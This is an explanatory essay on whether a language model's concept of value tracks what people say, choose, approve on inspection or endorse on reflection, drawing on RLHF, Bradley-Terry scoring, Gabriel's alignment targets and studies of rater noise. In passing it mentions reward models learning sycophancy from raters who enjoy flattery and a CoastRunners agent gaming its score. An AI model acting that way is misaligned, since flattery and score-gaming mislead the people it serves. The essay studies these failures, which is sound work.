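# Said, approved or endorsed: which human attitude a language model's concept of value tracks

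## How a language model comes to have a concept of what people want

Large language models are computer programs that produce text by predicting, one fragment at a time, what comes next. Companies build chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude on top of them. When a user asks an assistant for advice or a letter, people would consider only some of the possible fluent replies good, and others would be useless or harmful. The model therefore has to sort replies, and the outcomes they would lead to, into better and worse. Whatever in the model does this sorting is its *value concept*. It need not be a single component that an engineer could locate, and nobody writes it by hand. It forms during training, from text that people wrote and from judgments of the model's answers by people and, more recently, by other models.

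In ordinary speech, "what people want" can refer to several different attitudes. Suppose Ana quarrels with her brother, who co-owns her business, and asks an assistant to write a harsh message ending the partnership. She reads the draft, rates it highly and sends it. A week later, after talking with her brother, she wishes she had waited. Her request is a *stated preference*, what a person says they want. Her rating is *approval on inspection*, a favourable judgement of a particular result, given what she could see and how long she looked. An observer would infer a *revealed preference* from her sending the message. The message lacks her *reflective endorsement*, which covers what a person would stand by after better information, time and careful thought.

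If Ana had asked for a soup recipe, she would probably have liked it, cooked it and had no regrets. In cases like that, an assistant would behave the same way whichever of the four attitudes it was built to serve. The dispute is about cases where the attitudes diverge, and which one a model's concept of value tracks in those cases depends on how the model acquired the concept.

### Learning from text

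In *pretraining*, the first stage of training, developers run a very large amount of text, mostly from the web, through the model and adjust its internal numbers so that it better predicts each next fragment. They don't label which passages are good, but much human writing is about people wanting things, getting them and regretting it, and a model that has some representation of what a letter-writer wants will predict the rest of the letter better.

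A model fresh from pretraining still makes a poor assistant. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a textbook on the later stages of training, compares how two models continue the text "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Meta's Llama 3.1 405B Base names George W. Bush, then moves on to the governor of Florida, John McCain, an executive order and calendar trivia about 2009. Tülu 3 405B, which has gone through the later stages, names Bush, gives the dates of his two terms and stops. Both models had the fact, but the later training changed which of many plausible continuations comes out.

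Lambert uses the term "elicitation view" for the idea that later training mostly draws out abilities the pretrained model already has. He thinks this view fits light retraining better than the heavy retraining that leading developers now do. To the extent that it also holds for values, a model has much of its concept of value before any human rates an answer.

### Learning from comparisons

The best-known method for the later stage is *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, or RLHF. OpenAI's InstructGPT set the standard recipe in 2022. The developer first trains the pretrained model on example conversations, so that it answers questions instead of just continuing text. Paid raters then judge which answers to the same prompt are better. InstructGPT's raters ranked four to nine answers at a time, which gives 6 to 36 pairs. The developer uses these comparisons to train a second model,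 the *reward model*, to score answers. Finally, the assistant generates many answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the assistant to make high-scoring answers more likely.

To get from comparisons to scores, developers usually rely on the Bradley-Terry model of preference. Write r(A) and r(B) for the scores of two answers. Then

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

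The right-hand side is the logistic function of the difference between the scores. It turns any difference into a probability. Suppose the reward model scores Ana's harsh draft at 2 and a gentler one at 1. The difference is 1, so the predicted chance that a rater prefers the harsh draft is about 0.73. A difference of 3 would give 0.95, and equal scores give 0.5.

For each comparison, training penalises the reward model by the negative logarithm of the probability it assigned to the rater's actual pick. The penalty is 0.31 if the rater picks the harsh draft and 1.31 if the rater picks the gentle one. In the second case, the adjustment is larger and moves the two scores closer together. Repeating this over many comparisons produces a model that predicts raters' picks.

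The formula limits what a value concept can pick up from it. Adding 10 to both scores changes nothing, so a score of 2 means only that a draft beats one with a score of 1, not that it is good. The formula also treats split verdicts as noise around a single underlying strength. If 73 raters in 100 prefer the harsh draft, the score is the same whether all 100 are wavering or two camps firmly disagree. It usually leaves out how strongly a rater preferred one answer, too. Meta added a term for this when it trained Llama 2 but removed it for Llama 3 because the gains had shrunk.

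The largest limit of the data is that each comparison records only which of two answers someone preferred just after reading them. In the terms above, this is approval on inspection, and it usually comes from someone other than the user. In Ana's case, the rater is a contractor who reads her request but has no brother or business at stake. The data also don't include what anyone thought a week later. If raters enjoy flattery, the reward model will learn to score it highly, which is one route to sycophancy.

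RLHF is now one stage among several. *Direct preference optimization* skips the separate reward model and trains the assistant directly on the comparisons, so the data still reflect the same human attitude. For mathematics and other tasks with checkable answers, developers reward correctness rather than a rater's approval.

### When the rater is another model

Lambert estimates that in 2026 a single human comparison costs about a dollar or more, and sometimes above ten dollars per prompt, while a language model's verdict costs less than a cent. So developers now get much of their feedback from AI judges. The developer gives the judging model some instructions, a prompt and two answers, asks which answer is better, and uses the verdict in place of a human comparison.

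Anthropic's *Constitutional AI* made well known the practice of training a model with a list of principles written by the company, called a constitution. A model revises its own answers using principles from the list, and the developer trains on the revised answers. A model also picks the better of two answers according to a principle, and the developer uses these choices as the comparisons for reinforcement learning.

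Lambert describes AI feedback as a default method, though it has not fully replaced human data, which many companies regard as a competitive advantage. His rule of thumb is that human comparisons are noisy but have little systematic bias, while AI judgments are consistent but more biased. An AI judge sorts answers using its own concept of value, which it learned from text and earlier ratings. The model being trained learns that concept from the judge, including any errors in it.

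### Pointing at the concept

A designer who tries to write down everything that matters to people will leave something out. *Indirect normativity* instead gives an AI a way to find out what is valuable. The EA Forum's *Indirect normativity*, a reference entry on a discussion site for effective altruists, gives the example of defining the AI's values by what a rational agent would value under idealized conditions. The writings it lists, by Nick Bostrom, Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, date from 2012 to 2014. The most famous version is Yudkowsky's *coherent extrapolated volition*, which appeals to what humanity would want if it knew more and thought longer.

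If a language model already has a usable concept of what is good for people, perhaps the designer can simply point the AI at that concept. Arbital's *Natural language understanding of "right" will yield normativity*, a page from a wiki on AI alignment, states this hope as a testable claim that if a powerful AI competent in natural language is told to "do the right thing", its understanding of "right" will yield what people would intuitively recognize as right.

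There is some evidence that language models have a concept of what people want, though the early examples are thin. The post *Large language models can provide "normative assumptions" for learning human preferences* describes asking GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, whether the chess champion Garry Kasparov really wanted to win a match against his daughter. GPT-3 answered that he more likely wanted her to play and enjoy chess. This is a sensible guess about an aim behind the visible one, but the post relies on this and a few similar cases. Ye and Moore (2023) argue for a related conclusion on philosophical grounds. On their theory of meaning, a language model already grasps human constructions such as morality "in concept", and they infer that popular alignment methods may be counterproductive under certain ethical frameworks.

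The Arbital page mostly lists reasons for doubt. It argues that categories such as "right" have boundaries that depend on human values, so a learner that prefers simple explanations may draw them elsewhere. It adds that if eighteen things matter but only seventeen of them differ between the good and bad examples, the learned concept will omit the eighteenth. A commenter on the page finds these arguments weak, because a more complicated concept is proportionally harder to learn and requires more data, but isn't a different kind of problem. The commenter also argues that "do the right thing" doesn't have to mean maximizing a rightness score, and that an AI could work from an incomplete set of tentative views about what is right, some of them firm, such as a strong objection to overriding people's autonomy.

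More data can help a model learn what people want, but only if it includes cases where what a person requests, approves of, chooses and later endorses differ. In most examples of people getting what they want, all four coincide. More recipes, for instance, will not show a model which of the four to follow when they differ, as they might when Ana is angry with her brother. A pointer to "what is good for people" would then pick out whichever attitude the model happened to learn.

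### What there is to aim at

A designer who wants a better target first needs to know the candidates. In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, Gabriel (2020) distinguished six, which the table applies to Ana.

| Target | The AI does | In Ana's case | Attitude behind it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions | what she tells it to do | writes the harsh message exactly as ordered | stated preference |
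| Expressed intentions | what she means by the order | ends the partnership, but makes no threat that she never intended | stated preference, read in context |
| Revealed preferences | what her behaviour shows that she prefers | treats her habit of sending such messages as a reason to write them | revealed preference |
| Informed preferences | what she would want if rational and informed | suggests waiting, if hearing her brother's side would change her mind | part of reflective endorsement |
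| Interests | what is objectively best for her | asks whether leaving the business is good for her, whatever she thinks | none |
| Values | what it morally ought to do, as an individual or a society defines it | gives weight to the brother's claims as well | none of the four directly |

Approval on inspection has no row in the table. Gabriel comes close to it earlier in the article, where he discusses training methods that only require people to recognize good conduct when they see it. He treats such approval there as a technique for reaching some target. Since then, RLHF on language models has made it what developers actually collect.

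Each of these targets has problems. Gabriel shows how literal obedience can go wrong with the examples of King Midas and an AI player in the boat-racing game CoastRunners that circled endlessly for points and never finished the race. Following people's intentions instead of their words fixes that, but people also intend foolish and cruel things. Revealed preferences are hard to infer because many sets of goals would explain the same behaviour, and because people's choices are little evidence of what they would want in emergencies they rarely face. Revealed preferences also reflect addiction, spite, and the low expectations of people who have got used to having little.

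Informed preferences are free of errors of fact and reasoning, but they can still have bad aims, since a well-informed person may want to hurt a brother. Reflective endorsement as defined above asks for more, because time and careful thought may change what Ana is trying to achieve as well as how. Aligning an AI with people's interests avoids helping them harm themselves, but theft may be in a person's interest. Gabriel ends up favouring values, which raises the questions of which values and who picks them. He looks for fair principles that people with different moral beliefs could endorse on reflection, rather than trying to find the true morality and install it. This is also a form of reflective endorsement, but it applies to principles for a whole society rather than to one woman's message.

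*What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (2024) objects that Gabriel leaves "values" too vague to put into practice. It adopts the philosopher Charles Taylor's idea that values are a language for evaluating options, for instance as noble or drab. Gabriel, Manzini and colleagues later described alignment more broadly, in *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024), as a relation among the AI, its user, its developer and society. They count an assistant as misaligned if it disproportionately favours one of them at another's expense. On that view, Ana's brother has a claim on the assistant even if Ana never changes her mind.

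### What researchers mean by "values"

Most technical papers do not draw these distinctions. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (Smart, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 94 papers in which values are a central concern, selected from 576 papers from 2016 to 2024 that cite four much-cited papers on training with human feedback. Two annotators read each paper and answered a set of questions about it. They found that 79% of the papers neither defined nor described "values". Preferences stood in for values in 82% of the papers, while 9% started from principles. About 91% did not say whose values they meant, and only 29 papers gave the number of human raters.

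Smart and colleagues build on *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024). *Beyond Preferences* argues against treating preferences as basic, whether in defining what values are, in learning what they are or in deciding how an AI should act. Smart and colleagues also describe a drift towards "alignment without humans", in which researchers call people unreliable, slow or expensive sources and replace them with AI judges or simulated people.

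The 82% figure may be too high for alignment research as a whole, because papers that cite four landmarks of preference training are likely to talk about preferences. The annotators gave the same answer on whether a paper defines value 75% of the time, but Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.22, where 1 is perfect agreement. Kappa tends to be low when most answers are the same, and a version that corrects for this gives 0.50. It still seems safe to conclude that most of these papers don't define value.

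Another difficulty is that the annotators had to choose between "revealed preferences" and "prescribed principles", with "not applicable" as the only other option. Raters' verdicts on pairs of answers therefore counted as revealed preferences. The InstructGPT paper, which Smart and colleagues quote, says that its procedure aligns the model to "the stated preferences of a specific group of people", mostly its own raters and researchers. Neither "revealed" nor "stated" fits well by the definitions used here, because the raters had not asked for the answers and did not have to live with them. They compared the two answers and approved of one more than the other.

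## What people say they want and what their choices show

People can find out what someone wants by asking or by watching what the person does. Both methods long predate ratings of an assistant's answers, and both now supply AI systems with data on a large scale, since people type instructions to assistants and companies record what people click, buy and skip.

### Instructions, answers and principles

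A stated preference can be an instruction, a survey answer or a declared principle. An instruction asks for a particular result, as when Ana tells the assistant to write a harsh message to her brother. A survey answer responds to a question somebody else chose, and it usually has no consequences for the person giving it. A declared principle, such as "family comes before business", covers cases the speaker has never thought about.

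Ana can hold that principle, say in a survey that she is satisfied with the partnership, and still order the message. An assistant built to do what Ana says would then have to decide which of her statements counts. Instructions, survey answers and principles also fail for different reasons. Instructions mostly fail because they leave things out. Survey answers are less reliable because people are polite and have nothing at stake. People rarely say how much weight each principle has, so their principles don't settle what to do when two of them conflict.

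### What a wish leaves out

Yudkowsky's *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* gives a well-known example of how much an instruction omits. He imagines an Outcome Pump, a mindless device that keeps resetting time until a specified outcome occurs. Your elderly mother is trapped in a burning building and you are in a wheelchair. The device doesn't accept English, so you show it her photograph and specify that the further she gets from the centre of the building, the better. The gas main explodes and throws her body into the air, away from the centre as you specified.

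If you rule out explosions, your mother might instead fall from a second-storey window and break her neck. Each patch blocks one path to a bad outcome and leaves the others open, because getting her "outside the building" was only part of what you wanted. You wanted her alive, preferably unburned and not traumatised. You would accept the death of the family dog to save her, but not the death of another person. The device also has a regret button and avoids any future in which you press it, but in the story a burning beam crushes you before you can reach it. Yudkowsky concludes that "There is no safe wish smaller than an entire human morality."

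A human rescuer would have understood "get my mother out", because the rescuer would never have considered blowing up the building. Instructions between people work because the listener fills in most of the conditions.

The disaster in the story also depends on how hard the device searches. Firefighters bring people out of burning buildings far more often than explosions do, so a device that picked among the usual ways of getting out would probably have produced a firefighter. A language model is also trained on a great deal of text about fires and mothers. In a note added in May 2024, Yudkowsky says the post is about how much information human values contain, which matters for what one would have to get a superintelligent AI to want. He rejects reading it as a prediction that AI will fail to understand those values.

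Ordinary requests leave things out too. In *Should I State or Should I Show?*, Ellis and Huang (2026) give the example of a traveller who tells an AI agent to buy the cheapest flight from Melbourne to Washington, D.C. The agent books a non-refundable ticket with an extremely long layover, which the traveller would have ruled out if they had thought of it.

### Answers with an audience and answers without a price

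People also adjust what they say to suit whoever is listening. For example, someone asked how much they give to charity may round up. Psychologists call this *social desirability*. In *Alignment Revisited*, Gu, Wang and Han (2025) summarise older work on people, writing that stated preferences tend to reflect ideals, intentions or socially desirable responses.

What people say they want can reflect sincere ideals as well as a desire to look good. Suppose Ana tells her mother that she wants to make peace with her brother. She may be saying what her mother hopes to hear, or she may sincerely mean it, and her words would be the same either way. A system that discounted every flattering answer would discard some sincere ideals along with the pretence.

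The effect of having no stakes is easier to measure, because researchers can ask people what they would pay for something and then see what they pay when the money is real. The difference is called *hypothetical bias*. In one common method for getting an honest figure when the money is real, a participant names the most she would pay for a box of chocolates, and the experimenter then draws a price at random. She must buy at that price if it is at or below her figure, and can't buy if it is above. Her figure never sets the price, so she gains nothing by understating it, and if she overstates it she may have to pay more than the chocolates are worth to her.

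*Accurately measuring willingness to pay for consumer goods* (Schmidt and Bijmolt, 2020) pooled 77 studies that measured both hypothetical and real willingness to pay, which gave 115 comparisons. On average, the hypothetical figure was 1.21 times the real one, so a person who would actually pay $10 says about $12. In 16 of the comparisons, people understated what they would pay. People overstated more for specialty goods, which they put special effort into shopping for. When researchers asked directly for a price, the predicted overstatement was 28% for specialty goods and 9% for everyday convenience goods.

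Schmidt and Bijmolt found that direct questions about what people would pay overstated real payments less than indirect methods, which have people choose repeatedly among products that differ in price and other features. The difference was roughly ten percentage points. Many marketing researchers distrust direct questions and expect the indirect methods to be more accurate because they resemble shopping. But presenting a question as a choice doesn't seem to help if nobody has to pay. This may also apply to paid raters, who choose between an assistant's answers without giving anything up.

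The size of the bias is less certain than its direction. *Factors Explaining the Hypothetical Bias*, a meta-analysis of 462 observations from 87 studies, puts the overstatement at a factor of two. *The criterion validity of willingness to pay methods*, which reviewed 159 comparisons from 50 papers, puts it at a factor of 3.2. Both concern contingent valuation, a survey method that economists often use for things without a market price, such as a cleaner river, which people have less practice pricing than everyday goods like chocolate.

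The figure of 1.21 may also be too low. Schmidt and Bijmolt say that they average the natural logarithms of the ratios, but the logarithms they list for two extreme studies they dropped, 0.91 and 0.96, are to base 10. The ratios in those studies were about eight and nine, so the natural logarithms would be about 2.1 and 2.2. If they also used base 10 for the other 115 values, their average corresponds to a ratio of about 1.54.

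### What economists read off a choice

If what people say is an unreliable guide to what they want, we can look at what they do. Paul Samuelson developed the economic theory of *revealed preference* in the 1930s and 1940s. When a person takes A although she could have had B for no more money, she reveals that she prefers A to B. To be consistent, she must not take B on another occasion when A is just as available. If her choices meet conditions of this kind, an economist can rank her options and predict what she will pick next without asking her anything.

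Choices have some advantages over statements as evidence of what people want. Choosing usually means giving something up, so people have less reason to do it for show. Choices can also reveal preferences that people couldn't put into words, and AI developers can collect data on choices without surveying anyone.

But the theory assumes that people choose rationally, which Gabriel's objections about addiction and lowered expectations call into question. The economist Amartya Sen raised two other objections that apply even to people who are thinking clearly.

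In 1977 Amartya Sen distinguished sympathy from commitment. If a stranger's suffering upsets Ana, and she gives money partly to relieve her own distress, she acts from sympathy, and the gift serves her welfare. If she gives because she thinks she ought to, and would be happier keeping the money, she acts from commitment. The bank transfer is the same either way, so an assistant that took it as evidence of what makes Ana happy would be right in the first case and wrong in the second.

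His other objection, from the 1990s, is that a choice taken out of its context can look like a different choice. A dinner guest sees a single apple in the fruit bowl and leaves it, though he would have taken one if there had been two. He appears to prefer nothing to an apple, and then an apple to nothing once a second apple is added, which violates the consistency condition. His choices are reasonable because he doesn't like to take the last piece, so to him "an apple" and "the last apple" are different options. An observer needs to know about his manners to make sense of his choices, and can't learn about them from the choices alone.

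### One choice that fits two opposite preferences

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, turned this sort of worry into a proof. Their smallest example is a hand of poker. The five shared cards are the seven of hearts, the tens of clubs and spades, the queen of clubs and the king of diamonds. Alice holds two more kings, which gives her three kings and two tens. Of the 990 two-card hands Bob could hold, only the other two tens would beat her, but he has been playing very confidently. Alice could fold and give up the hand, but she calls, matching his bet so that both show their cards.

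Alice may want the money, or she may want Bob and hope to flatter him by letting him win big. Either aim explains what she did, even though in this hand a gain for one is a loss for the other.

| | Alice wants to win the money | Alice wants Bob to win it |
|---|---|---|
| How she judges Bob's hand | by the odds | by his confidence |
| What she concludes | he almost certainly has the weaker hand | he probably has the two tens |
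| What she expects if she calls | she wins | he wins |
| What she does | calls | calls |

In each column Alice acts sensibly, given what she wants and what she believes about Bob's cards. An observer who sees only the call can't infer either her preference or how she reasons without already knowing the other.

The general argument needs only a little notation. Let R be what a person wants, written as a number for each action in each situation. Let π be her policy, meaning what she does in every situation. Between them stands a *planner*, p, which turns wants into behaviour and contains all her skill, biases and mistakes. An explanation of her behaviour is a pair (p, R) that produces what she does:

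p(R) = π

Now define a reversed planner, −p, which treats any set of wants the way p would treat their opposite, so that (−p)(R) = p(−R). Give this reversed planner the opposite wants:

(−p)(−R) = p(R) = π

Someone who pursues her goals competently behaves exactly like someone with the opposite goals who gets everything backwards. Any set of wants is compatible with any behaviour, because the planner that turns wants into actions could ignore the wants and produce that behaviour regardless.

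Watching for longer doesn't help, since the proof already assumes the observer knows exactly what the person would do in every situation. Armstrong and Mindermann agree that in poker we could, in practice, learn what Alice wants by watching how she plays when she knows Bob's cards, but only because we assume that a person who can see the cards will act on them sensibly. They call this a *normative assumption*, meaning one about what people are likely to want or what counts as roughly rational, which observation alone can't provide.

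The paper's main result is that a learner can't rule out reversed planners by preferring the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the explanation. Adding two minus signs barely lengthens a program, so the reversed explanation is about as simple as the original. Some absurd explanations are simpler than any sensible one, such as that the person wants nothing and just behaves as she does, or that she wants at every moment to take exactly the action she takes. A sensible explanation is longer because it has to describe human error in detail. For example, an irrelevant number can sway what people will pay, and it seems to do so more for chocolate than for wine.

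They argue that sensible accounts must be long, but label this a conjecture. The comparison of lengths also depends on using a reasonable programming language, because one could always design a language in which a favourite explanation is very short. The identity with the two minus signs doesn't depend on the conjecture or the choice of language.

An AI that guessed wrong about what a person wants could do a lot of damage. Using an earlier theorem, they show that if nothing limits what the person might want, then whatever the AI does, there is some set of wants for which it falls short of the best achievable result by at least half the largest possible shortfall.

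People often guess each other's wants correctly, and their guesses tend to agree. Armstrong and Mindermann infer from this that people share assumptions beyond a preference for simplicity, and they hope that a small set of these would be enough for a machine to infer the rest from data. GPT-3's remark that Kasparov would rather see his daughter enjoy chess than beat her came from an attempt to get one such assumption out of text. Another approach would be to ask Alice what she wants. Her answer is also behaviour, so the proof still applies to it, but assuming that people mostly mean what they say is much more modest than assuming a complete theory of human error.

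The result matters for companies that learn from purchases and clicks, because those companies also influence what people buy and click on. In an appendix, Armstrong and Mindermann describe a system that shows people manipulative advertisements and infers from their purchases that they really like the product. They would say that a system overrides a person's preferences if it puts her in a situation where her behaviour serves those preferences badly. Applying that definition requires already knowing her preferences, which a sales record doesn't contain.

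### Guiding an agent by words or by past choices

Even if neither source is reliable, it matters which one does better in practice, and two studies of people have compared them directly. Other studies, including one by Gu and colleagues, measure language models instead of people, looking for a gap between the principles a model states and the options it picks in concrete scenarios. These studies need care even as measurements of models. *Mind the Gap* (Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2026) tested 24 models and found that the result depends heavily on whether a model may answer "depends" or "equal preference".

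Ellis and Huang asked whether people communicate better with an AI agent through instructions or through choices. Their 267 American participants first made 13 choices between pairs of lotteries. They then spent at least a minute writing a prompt that described how they like to choose, with their earlier choices still on the screen. One agent, running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, received a participant's 13 choices, and a second agent on the same model received only the prompt. Both predicted what the participant would choose in 13 new but similar pairs. Any of these decisions, including the agents', could determine the participant's bonus, so people had a reason to write carefully.

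The agent with the past choices was right 74% of the time and the agent with the prompt 71%, a statistically significant difference. An agent that knew nothing about the participant scored 65%, so the choices added nine points and the prompt six. Two choices were as useful as the average prompt, provided that they came from difficult pairs of lotteries and not from pairs where nearly everyone picks the same one.

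The problem seems to be how participants wrote their descriptions. When Ellis and Huang had Claude describe each participant's preferences from the same 13 choices, an agent guided by that description scored 73%, statistically indistinguishable from an agent given the choices themselves. A written description could therefore convey most of the information in the choices. Claude's descriptions averaged 1,546 characters, while the participants' own averaged 239. The participants' prompts used "highest" and "chance" five times more often than Claude's, which used "expected" and "value" seven times more often than theirs.

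Observing people's choices helped most when those choices broke the textbook rules. Some of the lottery pairs tested for a pattern that the economist Maurice Allais made famous. Suppose someone prefers a certain prize to an 80% chance of a larger one. If both chances are cut to a quarter, she must choose between a 25% chance of the smaller prize and a 20% chance of the larger. Under standard theory, her choice should stay the same, but many people switch. Participants could show up to four such reversals. For those who showed none, the two agents did about equally well. Each reversal was associated with a drop of 4.1 percentage points for the prompt agent and 2.6 for the choice agent. This may be because people with less orderly preferences have more to explain.

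Participants were poor judges of which agent understood them better. When Ellis and Huang let them delegate their decisions to one of the two, 56% of those for whom it made a difference picked the more accurate one, which is not reliably better than a coin toss. The two kinds of evidence pointed to different lotteries in about a quarter of cases. Given both, Claude followed the written prompt in 67% of these conflicts, and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 in 49%. The paper connects this difference with how the companies train their models, but that is a guess, since the models differ in many other ways.

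The experiment scores both agents by how well they predict later choices, which limits what it can show about rival targets. If a participant's prompt described how she would like to handle risk and she then failed to live up to it, the prompt would count as a bad one. This probably matters little with small lotteries, but it would matter a great deal for someone who tells an assistant to keep him away from gambling sites and whose browsing history is full of them. Ellis and Huang leave to future work such cases, where temptation or the wish to look good makes what people say differ from what they do.

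### A feed built on clicks and a feed built on answers

On social media, what people say they want can differ from what they engage with. Platforms rank posts by predicting each user's engagement. In April 2023, for instance, Twitter's algorithm predicted ten kinds of engagement, including replying to a tweet and staying on it for two minutes. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) treats such a ranking as serving revealed preferences and tests whether users say they want the posts it shows them.

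In February 2023 the researchers recruited 806 Twitter users in the United States. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets the algorithm would have shown each user. They also collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. Each user then answered questions about all of these tweets in random order, including whether they wanted to see tweets like each one.

The algorithm's tweets were more partisan and more hostile to the reader's political opponents than those in the chronological feed, each by about a quarter of a standard deviation. They also expressed more anger, by about half a standard deviation. After reading them, users felt worse about their political opponents. Twitter's own experiments had shown that people spend more time on the site with the algorithm than without it, so going by their behaviour, users prefer it. But when asked, users rated its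 tweets only slightly higher overall than the chronological feed's (by 0.06 standard deviations), and they rated its political tweets lower (by 0.18).

Both feeds are based on what users did, but people decide whom to follow and hardly decide to linger on an insult for two minutes. "Revealed preference" covers both kinds of behaviour, so a designer who promises to respect it has not yet said which kind will count.

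Milli and colleagues then built a third feed out of the same twenty or so tweets. They scored each tweet 1 if the user had said they wanted more like it, 0 if they were indifferent and −1 if they had said no, and kept the ten highest. This feed was less angry, less partisan and less hostile between political camps than the algorithm's. But almost all of the improvement came from removing tweets by the user's opponents and attacks on the user's own side. Attacks on the opponents were about as common as in the algorithm's feed. Users' feelings about the two camps after reading did not differ significantly between the two feeds.

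People's considered answers can be more open-minded than their clicks on some subjects and less so on others. Milli and colleagues cite an earlier study of Facebook in which ranking by engagement increased people's exposure to their own racial or religious group, while ranking by stated preference reduced it. For politics, Milli and colleagues found the reverse. They suggest that favouring one's own political side may be partly deliberate, and not just a reflex that algorithms exploit.

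The drawback may be smaller on a real platform. The third feed had only twenty tweets to draw on, and the engagement algorithm had picked about half of them, so there may have been few civil tweets from the other side to promote. This feed was also an exploratory addition to the planned study, and the sample was younger and more Democratic than Twitter's users as a whole.

Users answered the questions right after reading each tweet, so these "stated preferences" are close to approval on inspection. Many of them might also have agreed with the principle that they should hear from both sides, and a feed built on that principle would have looked different.

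Milli and colleagues also tested a version that broke ties between tweets a user had rated equally by favouring those without hostility towards political opponents. The first version had broken ties at random. The new rule greatly reduced the hostile material without filling the feed with tweets from the reader's own side. The researchers added this rule themselves. It was not based on the users' answers, and it went against what they clicked on.

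## What people approve of when they inspect a result

The Twitter users rated each tweet after reading it. Contractors who pick the better of two answers and Claude users who press the thumbs-up button also judge a result they have seen. Developers like these judgments because people can often recognise a good result they couldn't have described in advance. For example, the traveller who forgot to rule out a long layover would notice one on the itinerary.

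But these verdicts are reactions, and the same person can react differently to the same result when the conditions change.

### What a verdict depends on

For any one evaluator, we can write approval on inspection as a function of five inputs:

approval = A(y, v, t, k, m)

Here y is the result, v is what the evaluator sees of the result and alongside it, t is the time she spends, k is her skill and knowledge, and m is when someone asks her to evaluate it. Suppose that an hour after quarrelling with her brother, Ana spends half a minute reading the harsh message addressed to him and rates it highly. The table changes one input at a time.

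| Input | What changes | Ana's likely verdict |
|---|---|---|
| y, the result | the assistant writes a gentler message | lower, because she is still angry |
| v, what she sees | the assistant puts the partnership agreement next to the draft | lower, because whoever leaves first has to pay the other |
| t, the time | she reads for ten minutes | lower, because she notices a cruel line about their father |
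| k, her skill | she has training in contract law | higher, because she can tell that the wording protects her share |
| m, the moment | someone asks her a week later | lower, because she has talked with her brother |

Only the first row involves a different message. A reward model trained on Ana's ratings would get only the message and the rating unless the developer also recorded the conditions. Without them, it would learn an average over whatever conditions the raters worked in. The function also differs between people, even under identical conditions.

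Ana gave her instruction, which is her stated preference, before any draft existed, so neither y nor v could influence it. She might ask for a harsh message and dislike it when she reads it, or prefer a gentle one she would never have asked for. In both cases, her approval is better evidence of which letter she wants than her instruction is. But she is still judging the letter, and she may care about what happens after her brother opens it.

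Reflective endorsement requires a person to think carefully about what they want. Generous inputs to the approval function would help, but a person can have everything in view, plenty of time, expert skill and a calm moment, and still only react. If Ana rates the message again a week later, that is another case of approval with a different m. It shows her reflective endorsement only if she has used the week for that kind of thinking.

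### How raters work in practice

Raters usually decide quickly. *PERSONAJUDGE* (2026) timed 21 evaluators on 100 items from each of two datasets. The median judgement took 48 seconds in one dataset and 47 in the other, not counting long pauses. Talking through the reasons afterwards took about five minutes on average. Raters also may not read every word. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025), which tracks the words a rater's mouse hovers over, points out that this can be reasonable, for instance when one answer is far too long.

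The format of the answers also affects how long raters take. In *Same Words, Different Judgments* (2026), raters who listened to an assistant's responses took 136 seconds per trial, while those who read them took 79. The two groups found the task about equally difficult.

People change many of their verdicts when asked again later. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants judged the same pairs of responses again after three days, without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same response in 68% of 75 comparisons, compared with about 50% expected by chance. Judgements that one response was "slightly better" were so inconsistent that the researchers tested their models only on pairs where someone had called one response "much better".

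*Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) concludes from research of this kind that ratings are more like survey answers than observations of a stable preference. If so, people who design rating interfaces partly determine the ratings, as pollsters partly determine answers by how they word a question.

### Raters who did not notice a swap

Researchers can test how firmly people hold a preference by swapping their choice for the alternative and seeing whether they object. In a 2005 experiment, people chose between photographs of faces, and the experimenters secretly handed them the face they had rejected. Participants noticed only 13% of the swaps at the time, a failure psychologists call *choice blindness*, and many gave detailed reasons for choosing the face they had rejected.

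Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, swapped some of people's choices in the kind of comparison that RLHF uses. Fifty online workers each judged 20 pairs of responses from a public dataset that Anthropic had collected for training assistants. On half of the trials, the next page showed one response, labeled as the participant's choice, and asked why it was better. For each person, four of these were responses they had rejected.

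Participants objected to 18 of the 200 swaps, or 9%, and 39 of the 50 participants missed all four of theirs. For example, one person chose an answer explaining that people had associated the planet Venus with the devil. The next page instead showed an answer claiming that Lucifer is a planet, and the participant praised it as specific and accurate.

Participants remembered their choices better than the headline figure of 91% unnoticed suggests. In 69 of the 200 justifications, they described the response they had originally chosen, not the one on the screen. Another 42 drew on the swapped response, and 71 were too vague to tell which response they described. About 40% of the participants showed some awareness of the swaps, though several did so only in a questionnaire at the end. Some may have noticed but not bothered to complain, since they were doing a paid task and could not compare the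 two responses again on the page.

The swaps also came after the participants had made their choices. Companies normally record the original click, so the experiment doesn't show that their labels are wrong. It does show that a rater's written reasons are weak evidence of why she chose as she did. Wu's participants agreed with the dataset's existing labels only 56% of the time, which is more direct evidence of noise.

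Wu also trained reward models on about 160,000 comparisons from the same dataset, rather than on the participants' answers. Before training, Wu flipped a random share of the labels. Flipping about 16% of them halved the average gap between a small model's scores for preferred and rejected responses. Halving the gap in a larger model took about 33%. Yet the small model's accuracy in predicting raters' choices fell by only 0.9 percentage points when Wu flipped 10% of the labels, and by 4.5 points at 30%. Wu argues that the usual accuracy check would therefore miss the damage.

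The gap between two responses can shrink while the model still scores the better one higher. Suppose two answers differ by 3 points, so that the Bradley-Terry formula predicts that 95% of raters prefer the better one. Flipping 16% of the labels at random reduces this to about 81%, which corresponds to a difference of about 1.4 points, about half the original gap and still in favor of the better answer.

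Errors did much more harm on pairs with close scores. Flipping the 30% of pairs with the smallest score gaps nearly destroyed the signal, while flipping the 30% with the largest gaps left most of it intact. This is worrying because people's ratings are also least consistent on close pairs. But Wu flipped all the close pairs, which is harsher than real uncertainty, since unsure raters would still get about half of them right.

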